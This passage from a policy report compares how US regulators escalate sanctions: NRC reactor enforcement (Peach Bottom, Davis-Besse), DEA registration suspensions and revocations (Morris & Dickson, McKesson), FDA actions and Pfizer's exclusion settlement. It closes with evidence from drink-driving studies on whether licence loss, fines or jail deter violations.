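| No credit for identification | $43,750 | $87,500 |

Holtec therefore had to pay $43,750. With a clean record, it would normally have paid nothing, because the NRC then considers only whether the firm corrected the problem. This method resembles Harrington's model, in which a firm that commits a violation also loses its lenient treatment next time. The NRC also warned Holtec to expect more inspection.

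A firm can also negotiate a penalty. The NRC had proposed fining Holtec $150,000 for the earlier security violations. After mediation, it cut the fine to $50,000, and Holtec agreed to corrective actions that inspectors would check.

### What changed in 2026

The NRC's current Enforcement Policy took effect on 27 February 2026. It keeps the same order of sanctions, and the NRC (2026) describes the revisions as lessons learned, clarifications and additions. The new policy adds sections on lost radioactive sources and spent-fuel stores, and changes many of the examples that staff use to choose a severity level. The agency first asked for public comments on the changes in December 2020.

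Under the revision, staff base a fine on the amount in force when they assess it, rather than when the firm committed the violation, so any inflation adjustment in between raises the fine. The revision also clarifies how the two credits work and defines terms such as "isolated" and "repetitive". Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) points out that it records an existing expectation that a firm settling through mediation will make broader corrections than it would otherwise have to. In July 2026 the NRC updated its staff manual to match and added a quicker process for the internal panels that decide cases.

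The revision also removes the descriptions of the colours on the reactor scale so that the agency can change its inspection programme without rewriting the policy.

### The separate scale for reactors

Since 2000 the NRC has graded most problems at reactors by colour. A green finding has very low safety significance, white is low to moderate, yellow is substantial and red is high. The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to set the level of oversight from a reactor's findings and performance data. At the first level, a reactor receives only the standard inspections, which take thousands of hours. Further findings lead to larger inspections, and a plant with repeated or multiple serious problems may face a shutdown order.

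Most reactors do not move far up this scale. In 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the programme were at the first level and five were at the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

Colour-graded findings do not normally lead to fines. If a violation caused actual harm, was wilful or interfered with oversight, the NRC returns to severity levels and considers a fine, though it may not impose one. In 2024 it issued a Level III notice but no fine to the operator of the Hatch plant in Georgia, where a senior technician had falsified radiation surveys.

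The middle of the pyramid for a reactor consists mainly of extra inspection. The paper-mill study found that inspections reduced violations much less than fines did, but the mill inspections lasted only a few hours, so the finding may not apply well to long inspections at a reactor. A long inspection takes up managers' time, can uncover further problems, and brings the plant closer to a shutdown.

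### Peach Bottom

The NRC had used most of its milder sanctions against Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania before closing it. Violations there cost the company $485,000 in fines between 1983 and 1987, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by TMIA, a local campaign group. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and the head of the agency's staff wrote to the company's chairman about the operators' complacency.

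On 24 March 1987 the NRC learned from a worker's anonymous tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the one running reactor within 36 hours; the other was already down for refuelling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), which the agency sent to every reactor operator in the country, staff had at times slept or been inattentive over at least five months, and their managers knew or should have known.

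The NRC acted because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, even though the sleeping had not caused an accident. Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2019) can still demand an immediate shutdown for this kind of reason, if a failure of the licensee's controls is bad enough to cast doubt on the licensee's ability to protect the public.

The order set no end date. Before asking to restart either reactor, the company had to give the NRC a detailed plan for complying with the rules. According to TMIA, the agency put off reviewing a reorganisation plan in October 1987 because the company had not dealt with weaknesses in its corporate management. Philadelphia Electric later changed its management, retrained the operators and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

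In August 1988, 16 months after the shutdown, the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest until then, and fined 33 current and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reports that these were the NRC's first fines on individual operators. The company decided not to contest its fine, which it shared with the plant's co-owners.

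Two years after the shutdown, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart. By then the closure had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement power and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That total was about 200 times the fine. Replacement power alone reportedly cost $5 million a month, which equals the fine about every eight days.

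Four years of fines had failed to fix Peach Bottom, but NRC staff concluded that the changes the company made after the shutdown order had addressed the "root causes" of the plant's problems. This favours the view that losing permission to operate matters most. However, the NRC closed the plant because milder sanctions had failed there, so the case provides little evidence about plants where a notice or a fine was enough.

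### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of 69 reactors to check for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's steel lid. A broken nozzle could let cooling water escape. Any operator that did not plan to inspect its lid by the end of the year had to justify the delay. A subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It sent five letters arguing that its earlier inspections had been good enough for the plant to run until a shutdown already scheduled for early 2002.

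NRC staff recommended closing the plant at once, but senior officials overruled them and let it run until 16 February 2002 (Toledo Blade, *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying*, 2006). The earlier inspections had been incomplete because heaps of boric acid covered parts of the lid. After the shutdown, workers found a pineapple-sized hole where leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through six inches of steel.

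This time the NRC kept the plant closed without a suspension order. It issued a letter listing six commitments the company had to meet before restarting, and later issued a restart checklist. It approved the restart in March 2004.

The agency proposed its fine more than a year after that, in April 2005. NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005) set the fine at $5 million for running the reactor with a leak and $450,000 for four wilful violations, including false records and false statements to the agency. The daily maximum for the leak alone would have come to about $75 million, but the NRC asked for much less, partly because the company had already lost so much in the outage. For each wilful violation, the NRC refused both credits and would normally have doubled the base amount, but the legal maximum of $110,000 or $120,000 prevented this, so the penalty steps had little effect where the company's conduct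 was worst.

The NRC had also referred the case to the Justice Department. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects, in a deferred prosecution agreement. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspections, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006).

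Prosecutors charged two engineers and a contractor, who faced up to five years in prison. Juries convicted both engineers, but neither went to prison. David Geisen, an engineering manager, received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine. Andrew Siemaszko, who had been in charge of inspecting the lid, received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine. His lawyers said he was a scapegoat who had spoken out about safety. The grand jury had looked at more senior people, but prosecutors said there was too little evidence to charge them. The case fits the pattern described earlier, in which junior staff face charges and prison sentences are rare.

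The NRC also banned several employees from the industry, most of them for five years. A penalty on FirstEnergy could not have removed Geisen from his job, because he had moved to a reactor in Wisconsin soon after leaving Davis-Besse. He worked there until his ban in January 2006.

The outage cost the company about $605 million for a new lid, other modifications and replacement power.

| | Peach Bottom | Davis-Besse |
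|---|---|---|
| How the NRC kept the plant shut | Suspension order | Letter of commitments |
| Time shut | About two years | About two years |
| NRC fine on the company | $1.25 million | $5.45 million |
| Criminal settlement | None reported | $28 million |
| Cost of the shutdown | About $250 million | About $605 million |
| Shutdown cost per dollar of NRC fine | $200 | $111 |

Davis-Besse lost about $800,000 a day while it was shut, so the NRC's fine equaled about a week of losses, and the fine and criminal settlement together equaled about six weeks.

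The $605 million overstates the penalty, though. No operator could have run a reactor with a hole in its lid, so part of the cost came from the damage rather than from the NRC. Peach Bottom is a clearer example because the order, rather than a physical breakdown, stopped the reactor.

### How often licences are lost

The NRC rarely suspends or revokes a licence formally. In 2024 it issued five orders, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. Three were settlements, one banned a person from licensed work and one imposed a fine. None suspended or revoked the licence of a reactor or of a smaller user of radioactive material, such as a hospital or a company that X-rays welds.

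The two groups differ more in fines. Smaller users received 54 of the 73 escalated actions that year and reactors received 18, but all 14 notices with fines, totalling $188,000, went to smaller users. In principle, the threat of revocation should also be more believable against a small user, because no city depends on that user for electricity, but one year without a revocation in either group is too little evidence to test this.

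A count of NRC enforcement actions over many years would need careful sorting, because the NRC can issue orders over unpaid fees, which may have nothing to do with safety. A count of formal suspensions would include Peach Bottom but miss Davis-Besse, even though both plants stayed shut for about two years and needed the NRC's agreement to restart.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating reactor site. They work there full time, watching operations and reading the plant's records, and specialists from regional offices visit to examine particular systems. A resident inspector can notice a faulty pump or a careless shift crew long before the problem would appear in a report to the agency.

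NRC inspectors still miss serious problems. Workers at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty for at least five months before a tip exposed them, and the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor vessel head was found by plant workers after years of corrosion. The NRC admitted that its oversight of Davis-Besse had lapsed, but it disciplined nobody.

In 2026 the commissioners approved the largest changes to reactor inspection since the colour scale began. They cut the resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent and for security inspections by 50 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC still expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, although some newer designs may not have any. The cuts fall on what inspectors do:

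- Residents have five fewer inspection procedures, with the most important parts moved into others. In 2025 the agency had already told inspectors to check the minimum number of items under each procedure.
- A team now examines a plant's engineering every three years. NRC staff had proposed doing it annually.
- The team that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems shrinks from four people to two and comes every three years instead of every two. This area of inspection had produced more findings than any other.
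- After the current cycle of mock attacks, the NRC will watch an exercise that the plant runs itself.

The NRC also stopped counting white findings in the Action Matrix when the plant identifies them itself, which gives plants a reason to look for problems. But several white findings can no longer add up to move a reactor from the second level of oversight to the third. From May 2026, new screening rules also mean that inspectors report fewer low-risk problems as findings (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). A fall in findings after that date will not necessarily mean that reactors have become safer.

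The case for cutting inspections is that US reactors perform well and many inspections find little. In 2025 the NRC carried out 156 security inspections at power plants, which led to 59 findings of very low significance and two escalated actions. But plants may perform well partly because they expect inspectors. Fewer inspections also make violations less likely to be detected, and the NRC has not raised its fines to compensate. The early stages of escalation depend on inspectors noticing small problems, so the agency may rely more on shutdowns after problems become serious.

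### Restart permission as a sanction

At Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse, the most expensive part of the punishment was waiting for permission to restart. A firm can pay a fine and carry on as before, but a shutdown costs more each week until the firm satisfies the regulator. The NRC did not have to calculate the right fine or wait for a trial, and the plants could not run unsafely in the meantime. A shutdown is also an easier threat to carry out than revocation, because the companies kept their licences and most of what they had built.

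In 2001 senior NRC officials rejected their own staff's advice to shut down the Davis-Besse plant. The company's employees had lied in letters to the agency to postpone a shutdown, and the NRC later said it would have acted differently if it had known the state of the reactor's lid. The cost of a shutdown can therefore punish a company for a safety problem but also give it a reason to hide one.

The Justice Department's penalty gives a rough idea of what the company gained. If the $23.7 million that went to the Treasury matches the extra revenue, the NRC's $5.45 million fine would not have deterred the lie even if detection had been certain. A loss of $605 million would have been enough if the chance of detection was above 4 percent. The chance was much higher, since the plant was due to shut for an inspection within months. A firm that weighed the risks correctly would have inspected the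 lid in 2001. But the employees may not have known how bad the corrosion was, in which case they would not have expected a long shutdown and the threat of one would have done little to deter them.

Peach Bottom's losses were public long before 2001, and they did not prevent Davis-Besse. But one failure does not show that the threat of a shutdown is weak, because nobody can count the violations it prevented. Every US reactor faces the same threat, along with resident inspectors and reviews by an industry body, so researchers have no comparison group without it. Comparing plants in areas with cheap and expensive electricity would not isolate the threat's effect, because expensive power raises both the cost of an outage and the profit from keeping a faulty reactor running.

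## How US drug regulators escalate

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers everyone in the United States who legally makes, ships, prescribes or dispenses controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. Without a registration, a wholesaler must stop selling these drugs and a doctor must stop prescribing them. The DEA revokes registrations much more often than the NRC revokes reactor licences, so its cases are better evidence of who loses a licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and inspects the factories that make them, more often acts against a single product or plant.

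### The DEA's ladder

A DEA investigator who finds a small error in a pharmacy's records can have the pharmacist correct it on the spot. The table shows the steps above that and is based mainly on the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019).

| Step | When the DEA uses it | Can the registrant still handle controlled drugs? |
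|---|---|---|
| Letter of admonition | Minor violations, such as poor record-keeping | Yes |
| Memorandum of agreement | More serious violations, such as failing to report all suspicious orders | Yes, on the agreed terms |
| Order to show cause | Violations that could justify revocation | Yes, until the final decision |
| Immediate suspension order | Imminent danger to public health or safety | No |
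| Revocation | Registration has become inconsistent with the public interest | No |

An order to show cause requires the registrant to explain why it should keep its registration. If the registrant asks for a hearing, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, but the head of the agency, the Administrator, makes the final decision, according to DEA's *Administrative Law Judges*. Once the DEA has shown serious violations, the registrant must accept responsibility without reservation and prove that the agency can trust it in future.

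Many registrants surrender their registrations before the DEA revokes them. In a campaign against pharmacies that dispensed very large numbers of pills, one DEA field division obtained 134 voluntary surrenders and issued 24 orders to show cause. Counts of revocations therefore leave out many lost licences, just as a count of NRC suspensions would leave out Davis-Besse.

The DEA cannot impose fines in its own proceedings. If it wants a financial penalty, it typically refers the case to the Justice Department, as the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains. The agency can threaten to revoke a registration on its own authority, but it needs prosecutors' help for the fines that make up the middle of most enforcement pyramids.

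Revocation also may not be permanent, because a registrant can reapply the next day. To refuse, the DEA must investigate again and offer another hearing. A DEA lawyer told the inspector general about a doctor who lost his registration for serious misconduct, moved to another state and got a new registration from the local field division, despite the concerns of the division that had revoked the old one. In another case, a field division that had spent years on the original revocation was too "worn out" to fight the new application and considered a memorandum of agreement instead.

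### Why immediate suspensions became rare

An immediate suspension is the DEA's strongest tool because it takes effect before any hearing. The agency used it much less from 2013, while opioid deaths were still rising.

| Fiscal year | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspensions | 24 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 45 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
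| Orders to show cause | 50 | 74 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 62 | 56 | 79 |

The DEA issued more immediate suspensions in 2012 than in the next five years combined. A former head of its drug-diversion office said the early figures were unusually high because of two operations against Florida "pill mills", clinics that sold painkillers without a medical reason. This explains only part of the fall. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions from 2010 to 2012 and one of the 43 from 2013 to 2017, but the average in the rest of the country also fell, from about 26 a year to about eight.

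The courts had also made the agency more cautious. In February 2012 the DEA suspended the Florida distribution centre of Cardinal Health, one of the three largest US drug wholesalers. Cardinal won a temporary restraining order by the afternoon of 3 February, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Cardinal Health is in trouble with DEA over suspicious order monitoring again*. Later that month the judge saw the rest of the evidence and let the suspension take effect, but he criticised the DEA for not presenting it all at the start. A DEA manager involved in the case said suspensions began to slow after that.

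The agency's investigators and lawyers also worked badly together. In 2015 investigators asked for the immediate suspension of a California doctor who had given opioids to three young addicted patients in exchange for sex. The lawyers refused, saying the file contained neither the prescriptions nor any patient records. The investigators took the case to federal prosecutors instead, and the doctor went to prison for 30 months. In that case criminal prosecution, at the top of the pyramid, was easier to obtain than suspension, the step below. Different lawyers might have decided otherwise a year earlier or later, but field staff told the inspector general that such refusals had made them reluctant to bring cases at all.

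### The 2016 law on imminent danger

In April 2016 Congress passed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. The DEA could already suspend a registration immediately for "imminent danger to the public health or safety", but the law had not defined the phrase. The Act defines it as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur unless the agency suspends the registration. It also lets a registrant submit a plan to correct the problem after receiving an order to show cause.

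Supporters said that companies needed a clear standard and that sudden suspensions could cut off patients' medicine. John Mulrooney, then the DEA's chief administrative law judge, argued in a law review article that the Act made it almost impossible to suspend a drug company immediately. A wholesaler is several steps away from the person who overdoses, so it is hard to prove that its next shipment is an immediate threat to anyone. An immediate threat is easier to prove against a pill mill with patients queuing outside.

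Suspensions had already fallen to five a year by 2015, so the Act did not cause the original decline, but it may have kept suspensions from recovering. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the DEA, thought its only real effect was that investigators had to bring evidence to the lawyers quickly, since harm from a year earlier would no longer justify a suspension. That is difficult in a wholesaler case, which may require years of shipping records.

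Judges have since decided such cases both ways. A federal judge applied the new test and dissolved the suspension of a West Virginia pharmacy, according to Brushwood's *Red flags turn yellow*. In *Gulf Med Pharmacy, Inc. v. Dhillon et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to lift a pharmacy's suspension. The Act has therefore not ended immediate suspensions of pharmacies, but neither case shows how a court would treat the suspension of a large wholesaler.

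### Morris & Dickson

Morris & Dickson, a family-owned wholesaler in Shreveport, Louisiana, was the fourth-largest in the country, with revenue of about $4 billion a year. Federal rules require a wholesaler to report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones, and to investigate them before shipping. The DEA started gently, sending wholesalers letters about these duties in 2006 and 2007. In 2008 its staff met the company's president, Paul Dickson Sr., and showed him which of his customers had made unusual purchases.

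DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) reports that the company shipped about 7,000 unusually large orders of oxycodone and almost 5,000 of hydrocodone, both opioids, between January 2014 and April 2018. The company sent the DEA three suspicious-order reports in that time. The decision also quotes an employee's note that one pharmacy had "Too much cash, too much growth". The company warned that pharmacy rather than reporting it.

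On 2 May 2018 the DEA suspended both of the company's registrations and issued an order to show cause. Within a week a federal judge ordered the agency to return them. The Associated Press (2018) reported that she thought the company had a good chance of proving that the DEA had acted arbitrarily. The acting Administrator withdrew the suspension on 18 May. In its order to show cause, the DEA had counted too many of the company's shipments as unusually large because it measured them against the median instead of the 75th percentile. The company's expert found the error, and a DEA statistician corrected it.

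The attempt to revoke the registrations continued. In May 2019 the company agreed to pay a separate $22 million civil penalty, which the DEA (2019) announced with federal prosecutors. The same month, administrative law judge Charles Dorman held a four-day hearing on the registrations. In August he recommended revoking both, citing the company's "cavalier disregard" for the rules. Anything less, he wrote, would teach other firms that they could expect a "mere slap on the wrist" if they promised to reform.

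The DEA then took 45 months to decide. It had averaged about ten months in earlier cases, which the inspector general already considered too slow. The agency partly blamed the company, which had asked for delays during the pandemic and spent a long time seeking a settlement. Meanwhile, Morris & Dickson kept shipping opioids. The company had hired Louis Milione, a former head of the DEA's drug-diversion division, to help rebuild its compliance system, and by 2021 he had returned to the agency as its second-in-command. The DEA said he had taken no part in the decision.

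The Administrator, Anne Milgram, revoked both registrations on 26 May 2023, two days after an Associated Press investigation into the delay. *Drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders gets license revoked* (Goodman and Mustian, 2023) reported that the revocation would take effect after 90 days, which left time for a settlement.

Milgram's main difficulty was that the company had improved. Even Dorman had called its new compliance system "impressive". She gave the improvement little weight, partly because the company had started the work only after the DEA acted against it. She reasoned that if late reforms could save a registration, any wholesaler could ignore the rules until the agency caught it. She also doubted that the company had really accepted responsibility. The compliance director it sent to apologise had played no part in the violations, and its president had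 told a court that the old system was "dang good".

Milgram's reasoning relies heavily on general deterrence. If the new system worked, revocation would have prevented few further violations, but it would have shown other wholesalers that they could lose their business after years of neglect. A quick decision would have been a much better deterrent, because by 2023 other firms had already watched Morris & Dickson keep trading for almost four years after a judge recommended revocation.

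Morris & Dickson appealed, and a federal appeals court promptly put the revocation on hold, according to the law firm Quarles' *It's (Apparently) Never Too Late Part II* (2024). In February 2024 the DEA (2024) announced a settlement in place of the revocation. The company admitted wrongdoing, gave up one of its two registrations, forfeited $19 million and accepted five years of extra reporting. The settlement also ended the appeal, so the court never ruled on whether the agency could wait five years to act on what it had called an imminent danger.

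In almost six years of proceedings, the company was without its registrations for about a week. Its two payments totalled $41 million, less than four days' revenue, though a wholesaler's profit is only a small part of its revenue. It also paid for a new compliance system, including a $3 million contract with Milione's consulting firm. The threat of revocation may well have made the company improve, since the work began soon after the suspension, but the threat had not had that effect during the previous four years of violations.

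Several pharmacies that Morris & Dickson supplied fared worse than the distributor, closing, losing their registrations or facing prosecution. One, Wilkinson Family Pharmacy near New Orleans, had bought more than 4.5 million opioid pills from the company, and a judge sentenced the pharmacy's owner to six years in prison, according to Goodman and Mustian (2024), in *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis*.

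### McKesson

McKesson, one of the three largest drug wholesalers, stayed in business through two settlements over its duty to report suspicious orders. In 2008 it agreed to pay $13.25 million for failing to report such orders, many of them from internet pharmacies, and promised the DEA it would monitor orders better. Over the next five years, its Colorado distribution centre handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious.

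In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million. The DEA also suspended the company's registrations for some controlled drugs at distribution centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida for up to several years, and McKesson accepted an independent monitor. Some of the investigators later complained publicly that they had wanted a fine of more than $1 billion and criminal charges.

This was escalation of a sort, since the fine was 11 times the earlier one and McKesson lost part of its licence for the first time. But the fine equalled only about seven hours of the company's revenue, which was close to $200 billion a year. Suspending four centres also costs a national wholesaler little if it can supply the same customers from others.

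In the Morris & Dickson case, the DEA revoked the registration of the company's second site, although nobody had alleged violations there, because the owners could otherwise have moved the business to it. The later settlement left the company with one of the two sites.

### Whether size protects a licence

The DEA's record suggests that large wholesalers are less likely than smaller ones to lose the right to sell controlled drugs. The agency has revoked the registrations of smaller wholesalers, including Southwood Pharmaceuticals in 2007 and Masters Pharmaceutical in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the Masters decision. It has not stopped any of the three largest wholesalers from selling controlled drugs altogether.

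Recent decisions are consistent with this pattern but are only weak evidence for it, because practitioners far outnumber everyone else the DEA regulates. The DEA (2026) lists 38 decisions on individual registrants in its notices from May to early October 2026. Thirty concerned doctors, dentists, nurses and other practitioners, and the other eight mostly concerned pharmacies and clinics. None concerned a major wholesaler. However, the agency has registered about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors and about 1.9 million practitioners. If all of them faced the same risk, the chance of finding even one manufacturer or distributor among 38 decisions would be about 3 percent.

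The three largest wholesalers settled with the federal government for more than $1 billion in total, and companies that settle never reach a decision on revocation. Morris & Dickson was unusual in fighting the DEA before an administrative judge. The delay in its case is weak evidence about the effect of company size, because the DEA also took 28 months to act on a judge's findings against a single pharmacy, going by the dates in Foley & Lardner's *Revoking Controlled Substances Registrations* (2019).

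Officially, a company's size should not affect the DEA's decision on revocation. In the Morris & Dickson order, the agency refused to consider what revocation would do to the surrounding community, and said it had long followed this rule. The rule doesn't apply to settlements, where the agency can still consider how many hospitals a company supplies. This is in line with the general objection that regulators hesitate to close firms on which others depend.

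Size probably also protects a licence in more practical ways. A large company can afford to go to federal court within a day, has other sites to ship from, and can offer a settlement large enough for regulators to accept. A doctor with one registration has none of these advantages. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to compare large and small registrants with similar violations, including those that surrendered their registrations or settled.

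For most registrants, though, the chance of any action is small. The DEA began 143 administrative actions in fiscal 2023, about one for every 14,000 registrants. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) found that the agency had fewer than 700 investigators for its 1.9 million practitioners and did not schedule routine inspections of them. Its computer system had approved about 1.5 million renewals in three years without human review. A dishonest doctor is therefore much more likely to be caught through a complaint from a patient or pharmacist than through an inspection.

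### When the DEA ran out of judges

The DEA had three administrative law judges in January 2025. By summer only Judge Mulrooney remained, and he retired on 1 August after postponing every hearing indefinitely (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025, *Effective August 1, DEA Will Have No Administrative Law Judges*).

The delay helped registrants that had received only an order to show cause, because they could keep trading, but it hurt those under immediate suspension, which had to stay shut while nobody could hold their hearings. The DEA kept issuing suspensions during this time. In December 2025 it suspended SmartCareRx, a pharmacy that then offered to stop dispensing the three drugs at issue and got no reply. The pharmacy still had no hearing date when it asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia for help, and many of its customers had gone elsewhere.

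On 30 January 2026 the DEA suspended the registration of Richie Pharmacal, an independent wholesaler that had been registered for over fifty years. Thieves had used a phishing scheme to steal 60,000 oxycodone pills from the company, and the DEA alleged that it had not properly reported the theft or checked its customers. In February Richie asked for a quick hearing, and in March it sued after the agency had assigned no judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Richie Enterprises LLC v. Bondi*.

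That month a federal judge partly lifted the DEA's suspension of a Florida pharmacy because the agency had not adequately explained it (Reisman, 2026, *Judge Trims DEA's Suspension Of Fla. Pharmacy's Permits*). By June the agency had a new chief judge, Derek Julius, who appears in Filter's *DEA Judge Sets Schedule for New Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). The agency also published more decisions, with 35 between July and early October compared with three in May and June combined, though some may not have involved a hearing.

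Like the reactor owners waiting for permission to restart, these businesses lost more with every week of suspension. The NRC told Davis-Besse's owner what it had to do to reopen the plant, but SmartCareRx could not get an answer, so it had no way to earn back its licence. A long suspension without a hearing incapacitates a business, but it punishes an innocent one as heavily as a guilty one, which weakens the incentive to obey the rules.

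### The FDA's ladder

FDA enforcement starts with an inspection. Inspectors leave the company a list of problems, and if its reply is unsatisfactory, the agency may send a warning letter, which it publishes. It can also refuse to approve new drugs from the plant and, if the plant is abroad, block its imports. The more severe steps are court action (which usually ends in a consent decree), withdrawal of a drug's approval, and criminal prosecution by the Justice Department. The FDA has only limited power to fine drug makers itself.

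The Indian drug maker Ranbaxy went through most of these steps. The FDA sent it a warning letter about one of its factories in 2006 and blocked imports of about 30 of its drugs in 2008. In January 2012 Ranbaxy signed a consent decree that kept drugs from the affected plants out of the United States until the company met the agency's standards. In May 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs, and the company paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. The process took seven years, but the import ban stopped the most suspect products at the border after two. Much like a reactor shutdown, this type of consent decree makes the company lose sales until it satisfies the regulator.

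Withdrawing approval removes a single drug from the market but does not stop the company from selling its other products. The FDA usually does this because a drug is unsafe or ineffective, not to punish its maker. The process can be slow if the maker resists. FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020, but the agency did not withdraw it until April 2023.

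Two cases in 2025 were faster. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, after patients died of liver failure. Sarepta at first refused to stop for patients who could still walk, but gave in three days later. The following week the FDA let it resume shipments to those patients. In August the agency immediately suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, after reports of serious side effects. Like a partial suspension, a threat against one product is easier to carry out than one against the whole company.

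The agency also used the bottom of the enforcement pyramid. In September 2025 it announced that it was sending drug companies thousands of letters about misleading advertisements, along with about 100 orders to stop particular ones. Even thousands of letters take little effort to send, but companies have little reason to fear them unless the FDA follows up on at least some.

### Exclusion and the Pfizer settlement

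Exclusion from federal health programmes may be a greater threat to a drug maker than any FDA sanction. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, pay for a large share of US prescriptions. The health department must exclude a company or person for at least five years after certain convictions, including felonies involving health-care fraud, and can exclude them for many lesser offences. One sanction can also lead to another, because the DEA may revoke an excluded doctor's registration.

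In 2009 Pfizer, then the world's largest drug maker, agreed to pay $2.3 billion, mainly for promoting the painkiller Bextra for uses that the FDA had not approved. A conviction of Pfizer itself would probably have led to its exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid, so a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company, Inc., pleaded guilty instead. Pfizer's lawyers had set up this company in 2007, on the day they agreed to settle an earlier case over kickbacks, and it had pleaded guilty in that case too. It never sold any drugs, so excluding it did not reduce Pfizer's sales.

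One of the prosecutors, Michael Loucks, later told CNN that prosecuting Pfizer directly would have hurt many employees who had done nothing wrong. Patients would also have suffered, because Medicare would no longer have paid for Pfizer's other medicines. Instead, Pfizer signed an integrity agreement with the health department that required five years of monitoring and reports. The $2.3 billion settlement was a record, but it equalled only about two and a half weeks of Pfizer's revenue.

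Pfizer and the prosecutors would not have arranged for a subsidiary to enter the plea unless they took exclusion seriously. But the threat of exclusion can do little to deter large companies once they expect such an arrangement. It is most credible against a firm whose products patients can easily replace, such as a maker of generic drugs with many competitors.

The health department then tried to exclude an individual. A subsidiary of Forest Laboratories pleaded guilty in 2010 to offences that included illegal marketing, and in April 2011 the department told Forest's chief executive, Howard Solomon, that it intended to exclude him. No patient would have lost a medicine, but Forest would probably have had to replace him to keep selling to the government. Nobody had charged Solomon with a crime, and the company fought the proposal, which the department dropped in August.

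## What studies find when they compare licence loss, jail and fines

The records of EPA, the NRC and the DEA show how often regulators use each sanction and what it costs firms, but not how many violations it prevents. To measure that, researchers need places that introduced one sanction at a time. They have come closest with drink-driving, because US states adopted licence suspension, mandatory fines and mandatory jail in different years.

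### Drink-driving

Some state laws suspend a driver's licence soon after a failed breath test, before any trial. Others suspend it only after a conviction, which can take months. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina (2007), in *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement*, studied both kinds of law in 46 states, using monthly data on fatal crashes from 1976 to 2002. They estimated the effects in each state, adjusting for other drink-driving measures, and averaged the results.

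Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina found that suspending drivers' licences before conviction reduced alcohol-related fatal crash involvement by 5 percent, saving at least 800 lives a year. Suspension after conviction had no discernible effect. They conclude that the speed of a punishment matters more than its severity. On that view, a revocation that takes five years, as Morris & Dickson's did, would deter very little.

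The certainty of punishment may explain part of the difference, though. Suppose that of 100 drunk drivers the police catch, 95 lose their licences straight away, but courts would have convicted only 70. The faster penalty is then also the more likely one. Keeping offenders off the road probably explains less, because fatal crashes fell by a similar proportion among drivers who had drunk less than the legal limit, most of whom would have had no reason to lose their licences. The threat of losing a licence seems to have made people drink less before driving.

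*General deterrence effects of U.S. statutory DUI fine and jail penalties* (2007), also by Wagenaar and colleagues, examined mandatory minimum fines and jail terms in 32 states. After states introduced mandatory fines, fatal crashes involving drivers over the 0.08 limit fell by 8 percent on average, though the results varied widely between states. Mandatory jail, the harshest of the three penalties, had the weakest results, with little effect overall. The two studies cover different states and the estimates are imprecise, so they do not show that fines work better than suspension.

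Other studies of drivers have mostly had similar results. *Fatal crash involvement and laws against alcohol-impaired driving*, an earlier study, estimated the effect of suspension without a conviction at about 9 percent during the hours when drunk driving is most common. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, a review, describes eight studies in which jail did not reduce reoffending and one fairly convincing study, of mandatory two-day sentences in Tennessee, in which it did. These studies followed people who had already been to jail, so they provide little evidence about general deterrence.

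Chile is a partial exception. *The Effects of Increasing Penalties in Drunk Driving Laws* compares a law that lowered the alcohol limit with a later one that required time in prison. Both reduced alcohol-related accidents and injuries at first, but only the prison law's effect lasted. Neither had a significant effect on deaths, perhaps because there were too few deaths to detect one.

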